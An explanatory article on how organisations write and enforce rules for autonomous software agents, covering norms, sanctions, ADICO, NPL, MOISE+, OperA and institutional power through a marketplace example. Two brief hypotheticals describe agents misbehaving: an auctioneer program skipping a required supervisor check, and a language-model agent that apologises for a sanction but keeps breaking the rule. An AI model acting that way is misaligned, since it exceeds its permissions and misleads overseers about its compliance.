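# How organisations impose rules on autonomous software agents

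## What norms, agents and organisations are

An autonomous software agent is a program that pursues goals by choosing its own actions. Many such agents now work inside organisations that did not build them, buying and selling on marketplaces, using websites and carrying out tasks for companies. These organisations need rules for the agents and a way to enforce them. Computer scientists have worked on this problem for about thirty years, mostly under the name "normative multi-agent systems". Such a system contains several agents and explicit rules, or norms, which the agents can follow, break, enforce and change. Researchers in the field first studied programs they had written themselves. Because of large language models, any business whose website an outside agent can visit now faces the same questions.

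### Agents that belong to someone else

A common starting definition is that an agent is a computer system that sits in some environment and can act there autonomously to meet its design objectives. It comes from Michael Wooldridge's 2002 textbook, and Guido Boella, Leendert van der Torre and Harko Verhagen repeat it in their introduction to AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005). Autonomy here means that the agent controls its own behaviour and internal state. It does not imply consciousness or free will. Other parties can send the agent messages, pay it or shut it out, but they cannot directly set its next action.

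Usually they cannot, because the agent belongs to somebody else. It acts for a principal, the person or company it represents, and runs on machines that the principal or a supplier controls. The organisation sees only the messages that arrive. A firm that sends out a purchasing agent has good reason to keep the agent's workings private, since they may include the highest price the firm will pay. *Regulated MAS* (Noriega, Chopra and colleagues; MAS is short for multi-agent systems) treats this as the normal case. It considers regulation worthwhile when agents have motives outside the system's control, enter and leave when they like, serve principals with conflicting aims, and may be malicious or incompetent. The problem is harder still on the open web, where agents come from different developers and cross legal jurisdictions and, as *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (Kampik, Mansour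 and colleagues, 2022) points out, nobody can control them centrally.

### A marketplace and its rules

Suppose an online marketplace for office supplies lets outside purchasing agents bid and pay. A hospital uses an agent to buy printer paper, and a wholesaler uses one to sell it. The marketplace wrote neither program. One of its rules is that a buyer who wins an auction must pay within 24 hours, and the penalty for missing the deadline is a week's suspension.

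This rule is a norm, which is an explicit rule about what an agent must, must not or may do, under some condition and often with some consequence. Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, borrow a schema from the philosophers Tuomela and Bonnevier-Tuomela, in which an individual of kind F in group G ought to perform task T in situation C. Here F is a buyer, G the marketplace, T payment within 24 hours, and C having won an auction. Replacing "ought to" with "must not" or "may" turns the schema into a prohibition or a permission. Andrighetto and colleagues add that a norm should be followable, meaning that the agent is physically able both to comply and not to comply. For example, the winning buyer cannot comply if the marketplace's payment page is down for the full 24 hours.

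People also use "norm" more loosely, for what members of a group normally do and expect of each other. The same volume distinguishes norms that an authority issues from norms that grow out of mutual expectations. An organisation that writes rules for incoming agents mainly uses the first kind, though mutual expectations may also develop among the agents.

Constitutive rules make one thing count as another. On this marketplace, one such rule makes a correctly formatted message from a registered account count as a binding bid, though the same message would bind nobody elsewhere. Without that rule there would be no bids, so no buyer could owe money.

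The payment norm applies to a role rather than to a particular program. A role is a position that carries duties, permissions and powers whichever agent fills it, so an agent that buys in the morning and sells in the afternoon is subject to different norms at different times. An organisation is a lasting structure of roles, rules and goals that agents join and that exists independently of any one member. Kampik and colleagues describe organisations as entirely virtual and passive, so the members have to create the norms, obey or violate them, and enforce and revise them. When "the marketplace" suspends an account, the action is taken by an employee or program whose role includes that power.

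A sanction is a consequence attached to a violation, such as suspension, a fine, a loss of reputation or permanent removal. The logician Alan Ross Anderson defined obligation in terms of sanctions. He proposed that p is obligatory if its falsity necessarily brings the sanction S, written O(p) = □(¬p → S). Critics objected that many violations go unpunished, and Anderson replied that S need only mean that something bad, or a violation, had occurred. This reply preserves the formula, but S no longer has to be a punishment. A violation and its sanction are separate events, and somebody has to make the second follow the first.

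Someone also has to bear the sanction. Noriega and colleagues argue that where agents merely represent people, the rules apply to the people. They compare this to a business owner who has an accountant prepare a government filing. The owner is responsible for the filing unless the accountant has broken the rules of accountancy. So if the hospital's agent wins the paper and never pays, the hospital is suspended.

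### Barriers and inspectors

An organisation can make a norm hold in two quite different ways, and the usual names for them go back to Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot. In a paper of 1993, which *Normative Systems* quotes, Jones and Sergot took a very general view in which law, computer systems and many other kinds of organisation belong together at the right level of abstraction. Regimentation makes a violation impossible by blocking the forbidden action. Enforcement leaves the violation possible, then detects it and attaches a consequence. (Noriega and colleagues call this second approach "regulation".)

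Public transport uses both kinds of control. A metro station regiments its ticket rule with a barrier that stays shut until the passenger presents a ticket. Anybody can board a train that has no barriers, but an inspector may check tickets and fine any passenger without one. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen used these two examples in the AISB volume to illustrate what they called preventative and detective control.

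A barrier prevents most violations but not all, because a determined passenger can break it, as Andrighetto and colleagues point out. A more serious limit is that barriers suit prohibitions, not obligations. An obligation requires the agent to do something, and an organisation that does not control the agent's program cannot make it act. It can only reward the agent for acting or penalise it for failing to. The marketplace can reject a bid from an account that holds no money, but it cannot make the hospital's agent send a payment. It could require a deposit and deduct the price itself, but that would replace the buyer's obligation to pay with a transfer made by the marketplace.

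According to Noriega and colleagues, a system can regiment only what it represents and manipulates itself. A bank can regiment the rule that an account never goes below zero, because the balance is a number in the bank's records. It cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more money than he has. The wholesaler's shipment of the paper also happens outside the marketplace's records, so the marketplace can only enforce rules about it. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026), a research agenda for the agents that may come to manage buildings and energy, makes a similar distinction. Software can refuse to execute a command that breaks a rule, but if the rule concerns a physical state, refusing the command does not guarantee that state.

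A perfectly regimented rule may not be a norm at all. Noriega and colleagues liken a constraint that nobody can violate to the conservation of energy. John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa gave a more practical reason to account for violations in a 1993 preface, which both the AISB introduction and Andrighetto and colleagues quote. They argued that designers who rule out illegal behaviour by specification cannot then specify what should happen when it occurs. The practical reason seems stronger, because it applies whether or not the rule counts as a norm. For example, a marketplace that assumes every bid has money behind it will have no procedure to follow if the funds check fails.

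### From social laws to a field

The early formal work did not use inspectors. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) considered a Stanford project to fill a building with about a hundred mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. One programmer could not plausibly write all the code, and would have to rewrite it whenever a robot came or went. But if everyone programmed freely, the robots would either overwhelm a central arbiter with conflicts or have to negotiate at every step. As a middle course, Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed a social law, which is a restriction that every programmer accepts in advance, such as keeping to the right of the path. If all robots obey this law, no two meet head-on, and they need neither an arbiter nor negotiation.

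The designer of a law must decide how much freedom to leave the agents, and the paper explores this choice with robots on an n × n grid. Under its first traffic law, for robots that cannot sense one another, every robot follows the same snaking circuit. The robots never collide, and each reaches its goal in on the order of n² steps, but a robot may have to tour the whole grid to reach the next square. The second law, for robots that can see others one square away, lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original and lets the first robot to arrive at a junction go first. Robots can then plan routes close to the best possible. Shoham and Tennenholtz also asked whether a computer could find useful laws automatically, and proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

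These guarantees hold only if every programmer obeys. In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) acknowledged that obeying some laws may be irrational when each agent has a different designer. He modelled an encounter as a game in which one agent chooses from a set of strategies S and the other from a set T. A social law restricts them to permitted subsets S′ and T′. The law is useful, for a target payoff q, if each agent has a permitted strategy that guarantees it at least q whatever permitted strategy the other picks. For the law to be stable, neither agent can also have a forbidden strategy that would guarantee it more while the other obeys. Tennenholtz further required that all of an agent's permitted strategies guarantee it the same payoff. Some encounters have no stable law, and finding one is computationally intractable in general. Where no stable law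 exists, an organisation has to change the payoffs, for example through sanctions.

Later researchers moved the rules out of the agents and into the organisation. In the electronic institutions that Esteva and colleagues described in 2001, a machine-readable specification sets out roles and norms, and software between the agents and the institution admits agents and applies sanctions. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen chaired the first symposium on normative multi-agent systems in Hertfordshire in April 2005, and seminars followed at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany in 2007, 2009 and 2012. One definition from these early meetings requires that agents can decide whether to follow the explicitly represented norms, and that the system specifies how far agents may modify them.

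### Programmed and learned reasoning

For most of the field's history, researchers wrote by hand the reasoning that an agent uses to decide whether to follow a norm, often by building a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true of the world, itself and other agents. Desires are goals it would like to bring about, and they may conflict. Intentions are the desires it has adopted for active pursuit, and they must be consistent. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes the cycle in which the agent updates its beliefs, generates desires based on those beliefs and its current intentions, filters out desires that look unrealistic or unachievable, and acts on the rest. For example, a BDI buyer might want both the cheapest paper and delivery tomorrow, believe that no seller offers both, and adopt only the second goal.

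The designer of such a program can store a norm, such as the payment rule, among the agent's beliefs and have the agent consult it before adopting an intention. An agent that can take a norm and its consequences into account is called norm-aware. Kampik and colleagues describe such an agent as weighing how well the norm fits its goals, what the penalty is and how likely enforcement is.

A language-model agent relies on the learned reasoning of a large language model to make its decisions, usually following instructions in plain text. In *Contemporary Agent Technology*, Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025) contrast the explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans of older agents with the knowledge that a language model picks up in training, which they call a black box. They illustrate the difference with how each system handles a new fact. An older knowledge-based system adds the fact to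 a store that its developers can read and edit. A language model can use a fact from its prompt only while the prompt lasts, and the model itself doesn't change. Changing the model takes further training, which is expensive. If the payment rule is in the prompt, the agent therefore has to receive it again in every new session, either from its memory files or from the marketplace.

The newer agents do have a large advantage, because a language model can take a norm in ordinary language. Earlier approaches required people to translate each norm into logic by hand, as *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) recounts. In the experiments of *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), the agents receive their norms as part of the prompt, in plain words such as "do not post toxic content". However, nobody can point to the line of code where the rule takes effect. The marketplace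 could in principle work out how a BDI buyer would treat the payment rule by reading the buyer's full source code. If the buyer were a language model, the marketplace would still have to watch what it did, even with access to the billions of numbers that make up the model.

Because of this difference, *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) objects to the usual account of how norms emerge in normative multi-agent systems. On that account, a norm exists once a set share of the population (thresholds range from 35 to 100 per cent) has adopted a behaviour through a mechanism the researchers specified beforehand, such as learning or punishment. This assumes that the agents have a designed cognitive mechanism, which is reasonable when the experimenter built them, but researchers may not know what mechanism produces a language model's behaviour.

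Anagnou and Salge propose to look only at behaviour. They define a norm as a regularity in a community that the members themselves maintain. The members must be able to affect one another, each must act as if something is at stake, and they must be able to reward or punish each other through that stake. Similar communities must also be able to settle on different regularities, as countries did with which side of the road to drive on. To test for these elements, a researcher can check whether behaviour converges, remove the means of reward and punishment to see whether the regularity disappears, and run the system many times to see whether the outcome varies.

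Anagnou and Salge apply the definition to an experiment by Ashery and colleagues, in which 24 language-model agents met in random pairs and each picked a name from a list of ten. Each agent gained 100 points if the two names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The populations settled on a shared name, and the name varied between runs, so the result counts as a norm, although Anagnou and Salge note that the experimenters had supplied the stake. Flint and colleagues later found, with two words to choose from, that populations above a critical size settle on the same word every time. Above that size, the regularity fails the third test and is no longer a norm. The critical size ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words.

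The objection applies to some kinds of norm more than others. The marketplace's payment rule exists from the moment the marketplace issues it, whatever goes on inside the buyers. It would still be an explicit norm if every buyer ignored it, although Anagnou and Salge's tests would then find no norm. The older vocabulary of roles, norms and sanctions therefore still works for issued rules. The assumption that sanctions will deter agents is less secure. The designer of a BDI buyer specifies what the buyer stands to lose, but a week's suspension deters a language-model buyer only if the model acts as though suspension matters. That depends on its prompt and training, so it has to be tested by experiment. Anagnou and Salge warn that the experiment must measure actions, because a language-model agent may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, then carry on as before.

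## How rules are written for software agents

Employees can apply a short rule because they know from experience what it leaves out. A program has no such experience, so whoever writes the rule must supply the missing details. Suppose the office-supplies marketplace replaces its week-long suspension with a deposit and adds to its terms that "a winning bidder must pay within 24 hours or lose its deposit". A new employee could enforce this on their first morning, but a programmer would first have to ask when the 24 hours begin, what counts as paying, and who takes the deposit.

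### The five parts of a rule

A useful method for analysing the sentence comes from political science. *A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) divides the rules that people live by into five standard components, known by the initials ADICO (the I comes from "aim").

| Part | What it holds | In the payment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Who the statement applies to | A winning bidder |
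| Deontic | Must, must not or may | Must |
| Aim | The action or outcome | Pay |
| Condition | When, where or if | Within 24 hours |
| Or else | The consequence of disobeying | Lose its deposit |

A statement with all five parts is a "rule" in this grammar. One without an or-else is a "norm", and one that also lacks a deontic is a "strategy", such as "winning bidders pay within 24 hours", which puts nobody under a duty. (Computer scientists say "norm" with or without an or-else, so they would call the payment rule a norm.) Basurto, Kingsley and colleagues (2010), in *A Systematic Approach to Institutional Analysis*, were the first to code legislation this way, using a US transport law and Georgia's abortion policy. One sentence from the transport law requires metropolitan planning organisations to coordinate their plans when a project crosses a boundary between them, but it has no or-else.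 An organisation can use the grammar as a checklist, since an empty or-else row means it has not decided what to do when an agent disobeys.

The condition row combines two things that a program has to keep separate. Frantz and Siddiki's *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (2020) splits it into an activation condition, which determines when the statement applies, and an execution constraint, which qualifies the action. "Within 24 hours" is an execution constraint. If a programmer treated it as an activation condition, the duty would lapse after 24 hours and a buyer could escape it by waiting. The real activation condition is the word "winning" in the attributes row. No bidder owes anything until it wins, so the program has to represent winning as an event with a time attached. The codebook also has a slot for the object of the action, and here the sentence omits both the amount and the seller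 who should receive it.

They treat the or-else as a link to a second complete statement with its own actor and deontic. In their example, organic farmers must comply with the regulations, or else certifiers must suspend or revoke the farmers' certification, or else the US Department of Agriculture may revoke the certifier's accreditation. "Lose its deposit" has no actor, so the marketplace needs to add a statement such as "the payments office must transfer the deposit to the seller by five o'clock that day", and perhaps a third in case the payments office fails to do so. Basurto and colleagues did not require a second statement, because they wanted to code each statement separately. That is reasonable for analysing a law, but a marketplace that did the same would have nobody assigned to impose the penalty.

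### One rule, two auctions

Software also needs to know when a duty ends. Oren, Panagiotidi and colleagues, in *Towards a Formalisation of Electronic Contracting Environments* (2008), worked on automated contracts, with a car insurance broker and a repair company as their test case. They write a norm as a type (obligation or permission), an activation condition, a normative condition that shows whether the agent is complying, an expiration condition and a target. They build a prohibition as an obligation with a negated condition. In this form the payment rule could read:

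⟨obligation, won(b, a), paid(b, a) ∨ ¬late(a), paid(b, a) ∨ cancelled(a) ∨ forfeited(b, a), b⟩

Here b is a buyer, a is an auction, ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The label late(a) becomes true 24 hours after the auction closes. The normative condition therefore holds until the deadline whether or not the buyer has paid, and after the deadline only if the buyer has paid. The English sentence has no expiration condition. Without one, a buyer would still owe payment for an auction that the marketplace had cancelled.

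Oren and colleagues call the norm abstract while b and a are blank, and in that form it binds nobody. When somebody wins, the program fills in the blanks and creates a copy called an instantiated norm. This copy stays in force until its expiration condition holds, even if the activation condition is no longer true.

In *A Framework for Normative MultiAgent Organisations*, Boissier and Hübner (2009) track each norm through four states. A norm is inactive until its condition holds, and then it becomes active. It is fulfilled if the agent acts in time and unfulfilled otherwise.

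In auction 318, for example, the hospital's agent has put down a £50 deposit and bid £900 for paper. The payment norm is inactive until the auction closes. The hospital's bid is the highest when the auction closes at 10:00 on Monday, so the norm becomes active with a deadline of 10:00 on Tuesday. The £900 arrives at 15:20 on Monday, so the norm is fulfilled and expires, and the marketplace releases the deposit.

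Auction 319 closes at the same moment, and a school's agent wins it. The school's copy of the norm also becomes active, but by 10:00 on Tuesday no money has arrived and its state changes to unfulfilled. This change is the activation condition of the second norm, so the payments office has until five o'clock to move the school's £50 to the seller. The office's duty goes through the same states, and it also becomes unfulfilled if the office misses its deadline. The abstract norm is unchanged and can be used again for auction 320.

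The English sentence leaves two questions open. The first is whether a missed payment is automatically a violation. Boissier and Hübner call the school's norm "unfulfilled", not "violated", because they leave that to a separate judgement. A program can detect that no money came, but someone may still have to consider whether the marketplace's own payment page was down. The second is what happens if the school pays at noon on Tuesday. Oren and colleagues allow a norm to become "un-violated", and in the formula above a payment at noon makes the normative condition true again, provided the office has not yet taken the deposit. *Deontics and Time in Contracts*, by Watt et al., defines a violation in L4, a programming language for contracts, as the deadline passing before the party acts. Under that definition, a payment at noon would be too late unless another rule allowed it.

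Programmers can write most of this directly. One option is NPL, a normative programming language that the moise-lang project documents. In outline, the payment rule looks like this:

```
norm pay_for_win
   : won(Buyer, Auction)
  -> obligation(Buyer, not cancelled(Auction),
                paid(Buyer, Auction), 24 hours)
     if unfulfilled: forfeit_deposit(Buyer, Auction)
```

The line after the colon is the activation condition. The brackets contain who must act, how long the duty lasts, what the agent must achieve and by when. NPL also has an optional "if fulfilled" clause, which ADICO lacks. Legalese's *Module 6*, a lesson for L4 programmers, explains that L4 has the same pair of clauses, called HENCE for fulfilment and LEST for violation. On the marketplace, the HENCE clause would put the wholesaler under a duty to ship the paper once the buyer has paid.

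### What counts as a bid

In all these notations, won(b, a) is only a label. The marketplace's server receives messages and its bank reports transfers, but neither event is itself a win. In *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, Artikis and Pitt use the philosophical distinction between brute facts, which anyone can observe, and institutional facts, which exist because of an institution's rules. Physically holding an object is a brute fact, and owning it is an institutional one. Constitutive rules define which brute facts count as institutional facts. For example, sending a letter with certain wording counts as making an offer.

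The payment rule depends on at least three other rules. The first makes a correctly formatted message count as a bid, and it now needs a closing time. The second makes the highest bid at that time the winner, and without it nobody would owe anything. The third counts a transfer of the full price as payment once it reaches the marketplace's account. This third rule can decide a case by itself. If the hospital's bank sends the money on Monday and it arrives on Wednesday, the hospital loses its deposit, though it would have paid on time if the rule counted payment from when the money was sent.

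ADICO originally had no way to encode such statements, and Basurto and colleagues discarded all definitions before they began coding. Frantz and Siddiki created a separate grammar for them, in which a constitutive function, usually a verb such as "are" or "counts as", links a constituted entity to the properties that make it up. *IG Parser* (2025), which presents software for encoding rules in this grammar, gives the example that traffic lights are sets of coloured lights at road junctions. Here "are" is the constitutive function, and the traffic lights are the constituted entity.

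If a constitutive rule is not met, the thing it defines fails to come into being or loses its validity. Frantz and Siddiki call this kind of consequence existential. For example, a buyer whose message has the wrong format has not made a bid, but this is not a violation, as failing to pay would be. If a bid arrives a minute late, the marketplace could accept it and fine the sender, or it could declare that a late message does not count as a bid. The second option is much easier to enforce, since the marketplace cannot stop an outside agent from sending a message but can always deny the message any effect.

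Constitutive rules also confer institutional power, the standing to create facts of this kind. This power is different from permission. If the hospital has told its agent never to spend more than £500 and the agent bids £900, the bid still counts as a bid, because the agent had the power to make it but not permission. Artikis and Pitt criticise older work on modelling companies for using "empowerment" in both senses. A program that confused them would either let unauthorised agents bind the organisation or reject valid bids.

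### Attaching norms to roles

An organisation with dozens of roles and hundreds of rules needs a way to structure them, and researchers have built several organisation models for this purpose.

Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2002), in *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations*, presented a model called MOISE+ and used a football team to explain it. A designer describes the team's structure separately from its tasks, then writes norms that connect the two. The structure consists of roles and groups, with limits on how many agents may hold a role, which roles one agent may combine, and who may communicate with or give orders to whom. Roles can inherit from other roles, so a coach with authority over players also has authority over attackers. The tasks form a tree of goals. For example, the goal of scoring divides into getting the ball to midfield, moving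 it into the attacking part of the field, and kicking it at the opponents' goal. The designer groups goals into missions, and a norm such as obl(middle, m2, Any) obliges any agent in the midfield role to commit to mission m2 at any time. In the example, only the goalkeeper may start the move, but the others must join in once it has started.

On the marketplace, the goal of completing a sale could break down into closing the auction, paying the price and shipping the goods, in that order. The buyer's mission would include paying and the seller's would include shipping. The designer would not have to write an activation condition for either duty, because an agent only has to pursue a goal once the goals before it are complete. Boissier and Hübner express this as a general norm: if an agent has committed to a mission, and a goal in that mission has become possible, the agent must achieve the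 goal. They regiment some norms about the structure, which means that agents cannot break them. For example, an agent cannot take a role that is already full. Agents can still violate the norms about missions and goals. Shared programs called organisational artifacts block violations of the regimented norms and track the other norms.

The 2002 model cannot express the whole payment rule. Its time slot holds periods when an obligation is valid, such as Sundays between 14:00 and 16:00, but the payment rule needs a deadline counted from an event. The model also has no slot for a sanction, and it specifies who may talk to whom but not which messages they may send. Boissier and Hübner's later framework includes deadlines. *A normative programming language for multi-agent organisations* (Hübner, Boissier and Bordini, 2011) shows how to translate MOISE roles, groups and goals automatically into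 NPL, which can express both deadlines and sanctions. The designer can then work with roles and missions while the machine applies norms like the one above.

OperA, another organisation model, adds contracts with individual agents. Its organisational model describes roles and interactions. Separate social contracts record how particular agents agree to fill their roles, and interaction contracts record what agents agree with each other. An agent in a gatekeeper role admits new agents and settles their terms. A MOISE+ norm binds every buyer in the same way, but with a social contract the marketplace could give the hospital 48 hours, because its payments need two signatures, without changing the general rule.

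Vázquez-Salceda, Dignum and Dignum, in *Organizing Multiagent Systems* (2005), merged OperA with HARMONIA, a framework for highly regulated organisations, to form OMNI. It mainly adds levels that run from abstract statutes, through concrete norms, to the procedures that software carries out. One of their examples is the allocation of donated organs, where national and international regulations sometimes conflict and often change. If designers consider the law only at the start, its effects are spread across many design decisions by the time it changes, and nobody can easily tell which procedures to alter. OMNI keeps the links between the law and the procedures visible. For the marketplace, a value such as "sellers can rely on being paid" would lead to the 24-hour norm and then to the check that runs at 10:00 on Tuesday. Linking the three gives agents a specific procedure to follow and lets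 designers see why it exists.

Electronic institutions take the opposite approach and specify the conversation. They divide an institution's activity into scenes, such as an auction scene and a settlement scene. Each scene is a small protocol that a designer can draw as a diagram of stages joined by arrows, each labelled with a permitted message. An agent cannot bid after the auction closes, because no arrow marked "bid" leaves the closed stage. *Constraint rule-based programming of norms for electronic institutions* describes this as implicit prohibition and adds explicit prohibitions to it. An explicit prohibition could bar a buyer from a new auction while it still owes money for an old one, without the designer having to redraw the auction scene for that buyer. Obligations are harder to fit into the diagram. The settlement scene can contain an arrow marked "pay", but a buyer who defaults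 sends no message, so the institution has to add a deadline and a norm for what happens when it passes.

Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues complained that ISLANDER, a method for designing electronic institutions, fixes interactions so rigidly that agents cannot act autonomously. Their own framework, OMNI, uses scene scripts that list the states agents should reach and let the agents decide how to reach them. The complaint is fair for tasks like organising a conference, but less so for an auction, where every bidder benefits from knowing exactly which messages count. A marketplace might well use a strict protocol for bidding and looser norms for payment and delivery.

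### Rules for groups

The payment rule becomes ambiguous when buyers bid together. If three hospitals win a joint bid, "the winning bidder must pay" could mean that each pays a third or that any one of them pays everything. It is also unclear whose deposit the marketplace should take if no money arrives. Aldewereld, Dignum and Vasconcelos (2014), in *Group Norms for Multi-Agent Organisations*, argue that a norm for a group should name three sets of agents: the addressees, to whom the norm applies; the actors, who should carry it out; and the responsibles, who make sure that it is carried out and whom the organisation can punish if it is not.

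One agent may belong to all three sets, but often the sets have different members. Children under 16, who must attend school, are both the addressees and the actors, but their parents are responsible. When a removal company contracts to move a house's contents, including a piano, the company is the addressee and is responsible, but the actor who moves the piano may be a subcontractor with the right equipment. Like the subcontractor, the hospital's agent is the actor but is not responsible when it pays for paper, since the marketplace would take the deposit from the hospital.

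Aldewereld and colleagues classify group norms by who must act (each individual, a representative or the group together) and by who is responsible, with the same three options, giving nine combinations. "Program committee members must return their reviews before the deadline" is individual in both action and responsibility. "Project team members must file a meeting report within 48 hours" is worded the same way, but a single report makes the whole team compliant, so a program that expected one from every member would record false violations. Timing also matters for some joint actions. Committee members can write their reviews on different days, but people lifting a table have to lift at the same time.

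The three hospitals might choose a representative actor and collective responsibility. The lead hospital would pay the full price, and all three would lose their deposits if it didn't. The other two would have a reason to check that the lead hospital had paid. To keep such a norm valid as members come and go, Aldewereld and colleagues define groups by a property, such as being an agent registered in the consortium, or by size, as in a ban on gatherings of more than five people.

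Their notation leaves out the wholesaler. They assume that norms regulate a class of agents and are not owed to anyone in particular, which suits an authority better than it suits a sale. Artikis and Pitt review an alternative by Munindar Singh and colleagues, who write a commitment as C(x, y, G, p). The debtor x owes it to the creditor y to bring about p, and the group G settles any dispute. The hospital's debt would be C(hospital, wholesaler, marketplace, paid). The creditor can release the debtor, so a wholesaler that had run out of paper could release the hospital without involving the marketplace. Under the earlier norm, the marketplace would have to foresee that case and add it to the expiration condition.

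### Formal rules and plain language

All this notation takes effort, and the main return on the effort is that a machine can check the result. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, survey the methods, most of which use model checking, where a program examines the possible behaviours of a system against a formula. The formulas come from temporal logic, in which G means "always", F "at some point in the future" and U "until". A first attempt at the payment rule might be:

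G(won → F paid)

This requires that whenever a buyer wins, it pays at some point. No record of past events can ever show a violation, because the buyer may still pay tomorrow. With the deadline included, the rule becomes:

G(won → (¬late U paid))

The deadline must not pass before the payment comes, and a monitor can now identify a violation at 10:00 on Tuesday. Neither formula covers whether the buyer can pay. For that, a designer needs a logic that can quantify over possible futures. The rule can then require that a future in which the buyer pays remains possible for as long as the duty lasts. A marketplace whose payment page could fail for a whole day would not meet this requirement.

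Checking is most useful when rules interact. Suppose the marketplace forbids sellers to ship before they receive payment, then adds a rule that buyers may not pay before they inspect the goods. Each rule protects somebody and looks sensible alone, but unless buyers can inspect goods before shipment, none can obey the new rule and still pay on time. A model checker would report this conflict, which a person reading forty pages of terms might miss.

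Alechina, Dastani and Logan report that more expressive norms generally take more computation to verify. Vázquez-Salceda and colleagues describe a related difficulty with the level of detail. Norms written in abstract logic stay close to the original regulations, which makes them easier to verify, but they are hard to compute with and don't specify how a particular organisation should interpret them. Low-level procedures are easy to run but hard to check against the regulations.

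Formalising a rule still requires interpretation. Crawford and Ostrom hold that "must" has more force than "should". Basurto and colleagues gave the two words equal force when they coded legislation, and often had to infer who a sentence applied to. Two careful programmers could therefore turn the same policy into different code. The advantage of code is that the organisation makes these choices once, before any dispute, and can apply them to every agent alike.

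If the marketplace publishes only the English sentence, each agent must interpret it for itself. A language model can read "must pay within 24 hours or lose its deposit" without translation, but "or" could introduce either a penalty for breaking the rule or a choice between paying and giving up the deposit. Frantz and Siddiki's notation separates these, using OR ELSE for a consequence and XOR for alternatives. Suppose another supplier cuts its price overnight, so the hospital could buy the same paper for £700. An agent that reads the rule as a choice would give up its £50 deposit, buy elsewhere and save £150, believing it had broken no rule. An agent that reads it as a penalty might pay the £900, or might default knowing it had broken the rule. The marketplace would not learn which reading an agent had adopted until prices fell.

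For rules about money and time, it is probably sensible to keep both the formal and the English versions. The marketplace's own program would apply the formal rule, so whether a buyer lost its deposit would never depend on how its model interpreted English. The published English version would be longer than the original: "Payment must reach the marketplace within 24 hours of the auction's close. A buyer that misses this deadline loses its deposit and is in breach of these terms." The marketplace could also give an agent test cases, such as a payment that arrives five minutes late, and compare its answers with those of the formal rule. This would be an easy way to find misreadings, although an agent that answered correctly could still behave incorrectly.

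Other rules gain much less from being written formally. The marketplace may forbid sellers to post misleading descriptions, and a programmer can easily write that as a prohibition on misleading(d). But the marketplace's records don't determine whether misleading(d) is true, so a person or a language model still has to read description d and decide.

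## Who has authority to make, change and apply the rules

Authority inside an organisation comes from its own rules, including the authority to change those rules. The payments office is allowed to take the school's £50 deposit because one of the marketplace's rules gives it that job. The program that runs the auctions might have access to the same accounts and be able to move the money just as easily, but nobody would have to accept the result.

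### Able, permitted and empowered

In 1996 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot published the first formal account of this kind of authority, which they called institutionalised power. They started from constitutive rules and made explicit whose act it is that counts. A simplified version of their notation is:

E(a, X) ⇒ₘ E(a, Y)

An institution's rules can give an act a particular effect only when a certain agent performs it. In a marketplace, for example, the auctioneer's message "sold" counts as making a contract between buyer and seller. The same message from any other agent, such as a bidder, does not create a contract.

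The formula does not cover permission. Suppose the auctioneer is a program from an outside firm, and the marketplace forbids it to close any sale above £500 until a supervisor has checked the lot. The auctioneer skips the check and sends "sold" to a clinic that has bid £600 for chairs. The clinic has a valid contract, so the seller must deliver the chairs. But the auctioneer has broken a rule, and the marketplace can penalise the outside firm.

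| Case | Able to send "sold" | Permitted | Empowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auctioneer, after the check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Auctioneer, without the check | Yes | No | Yes |
| A bidder | Yes | Yes, unless a rule forbids it | No |
| Auctioneer, after the check, with its connection down | No | Yes | Yes |

The marketplace could have defined the power more narrowly, so that "sold" had no effect without the check. For chairs, that would be harsh on the clinic, which could not see whether a supervisor had checked the lot. For medicines that only licensed buyers may hold, it would be better, because a penalty afterwards would not get the medicines back. Either way, the software needs one test for whether a message takes effect and another for whether to record a violation.

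An early standard for messages between agents, from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (a standards body that first met in 1996), defined messages largely by the sender's beliefs and intentions. The Foundation's protocol for awarding contracts therefore left unclear which message created the contract, and other parties could hardly settle the question by inspecting the sender's beliefs.

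### Legislators, defenders and promoters

A regulator is an agent or office inside an organisation with authority to set, adjust or apply its rules. Some regulators only adjust limits for individual agents, such as how many queries each may send. Fabiola López y López, Michael Luck and Mark d'Inverno, in their paper for the AISB volume, distinguish three broader kinds by the norms that apply to them. Legislators may issue and abolish norms, defenders must punish violations, and promoters must reward compliance. On the marketplace, a rules committee could be a legislator and the payments office could be the defender of the payment rule. The accounts team could be a promoter if a norm obliged it to cut fees for buyers who had paid promptly for a year.

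A defender's authority comes from an enforcement norm, such as the one that obliges the payments office to take the school's deposit. In the paper's definition, norm n₁ enforces norm n₂ if a violation of n₂ activates n₁, and if

punishments(n₂) ⊆ goals(n₁)

This means that every punishment listed in n₂ is among the things n₁ obliges the defender to bring about. The school can therefore learn from the payment norm what it could lose, and the payments office can learn from the enforcement norm what to take. According to López y López and colleagues, this clearly constrains the defender's authority. However, the condition only sets a minimum. A norm that required the office to take the deposit and also close the school's account would satisfy it. To set a maximum, a marketplace has to add a further rule, such as one forbidding the office to impose anything that the payment norm does not list.

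Some norms have no enforcement norm, so nobody is entitled to punish an agent that breaks them. Where enforcement norms exist, the organisation may also want norms for punishing enforcers that neglect their duties. In the model, this chain of norms can continue forever, and designers decide where it stops. In practice, it probably stops at a human manager or a court.

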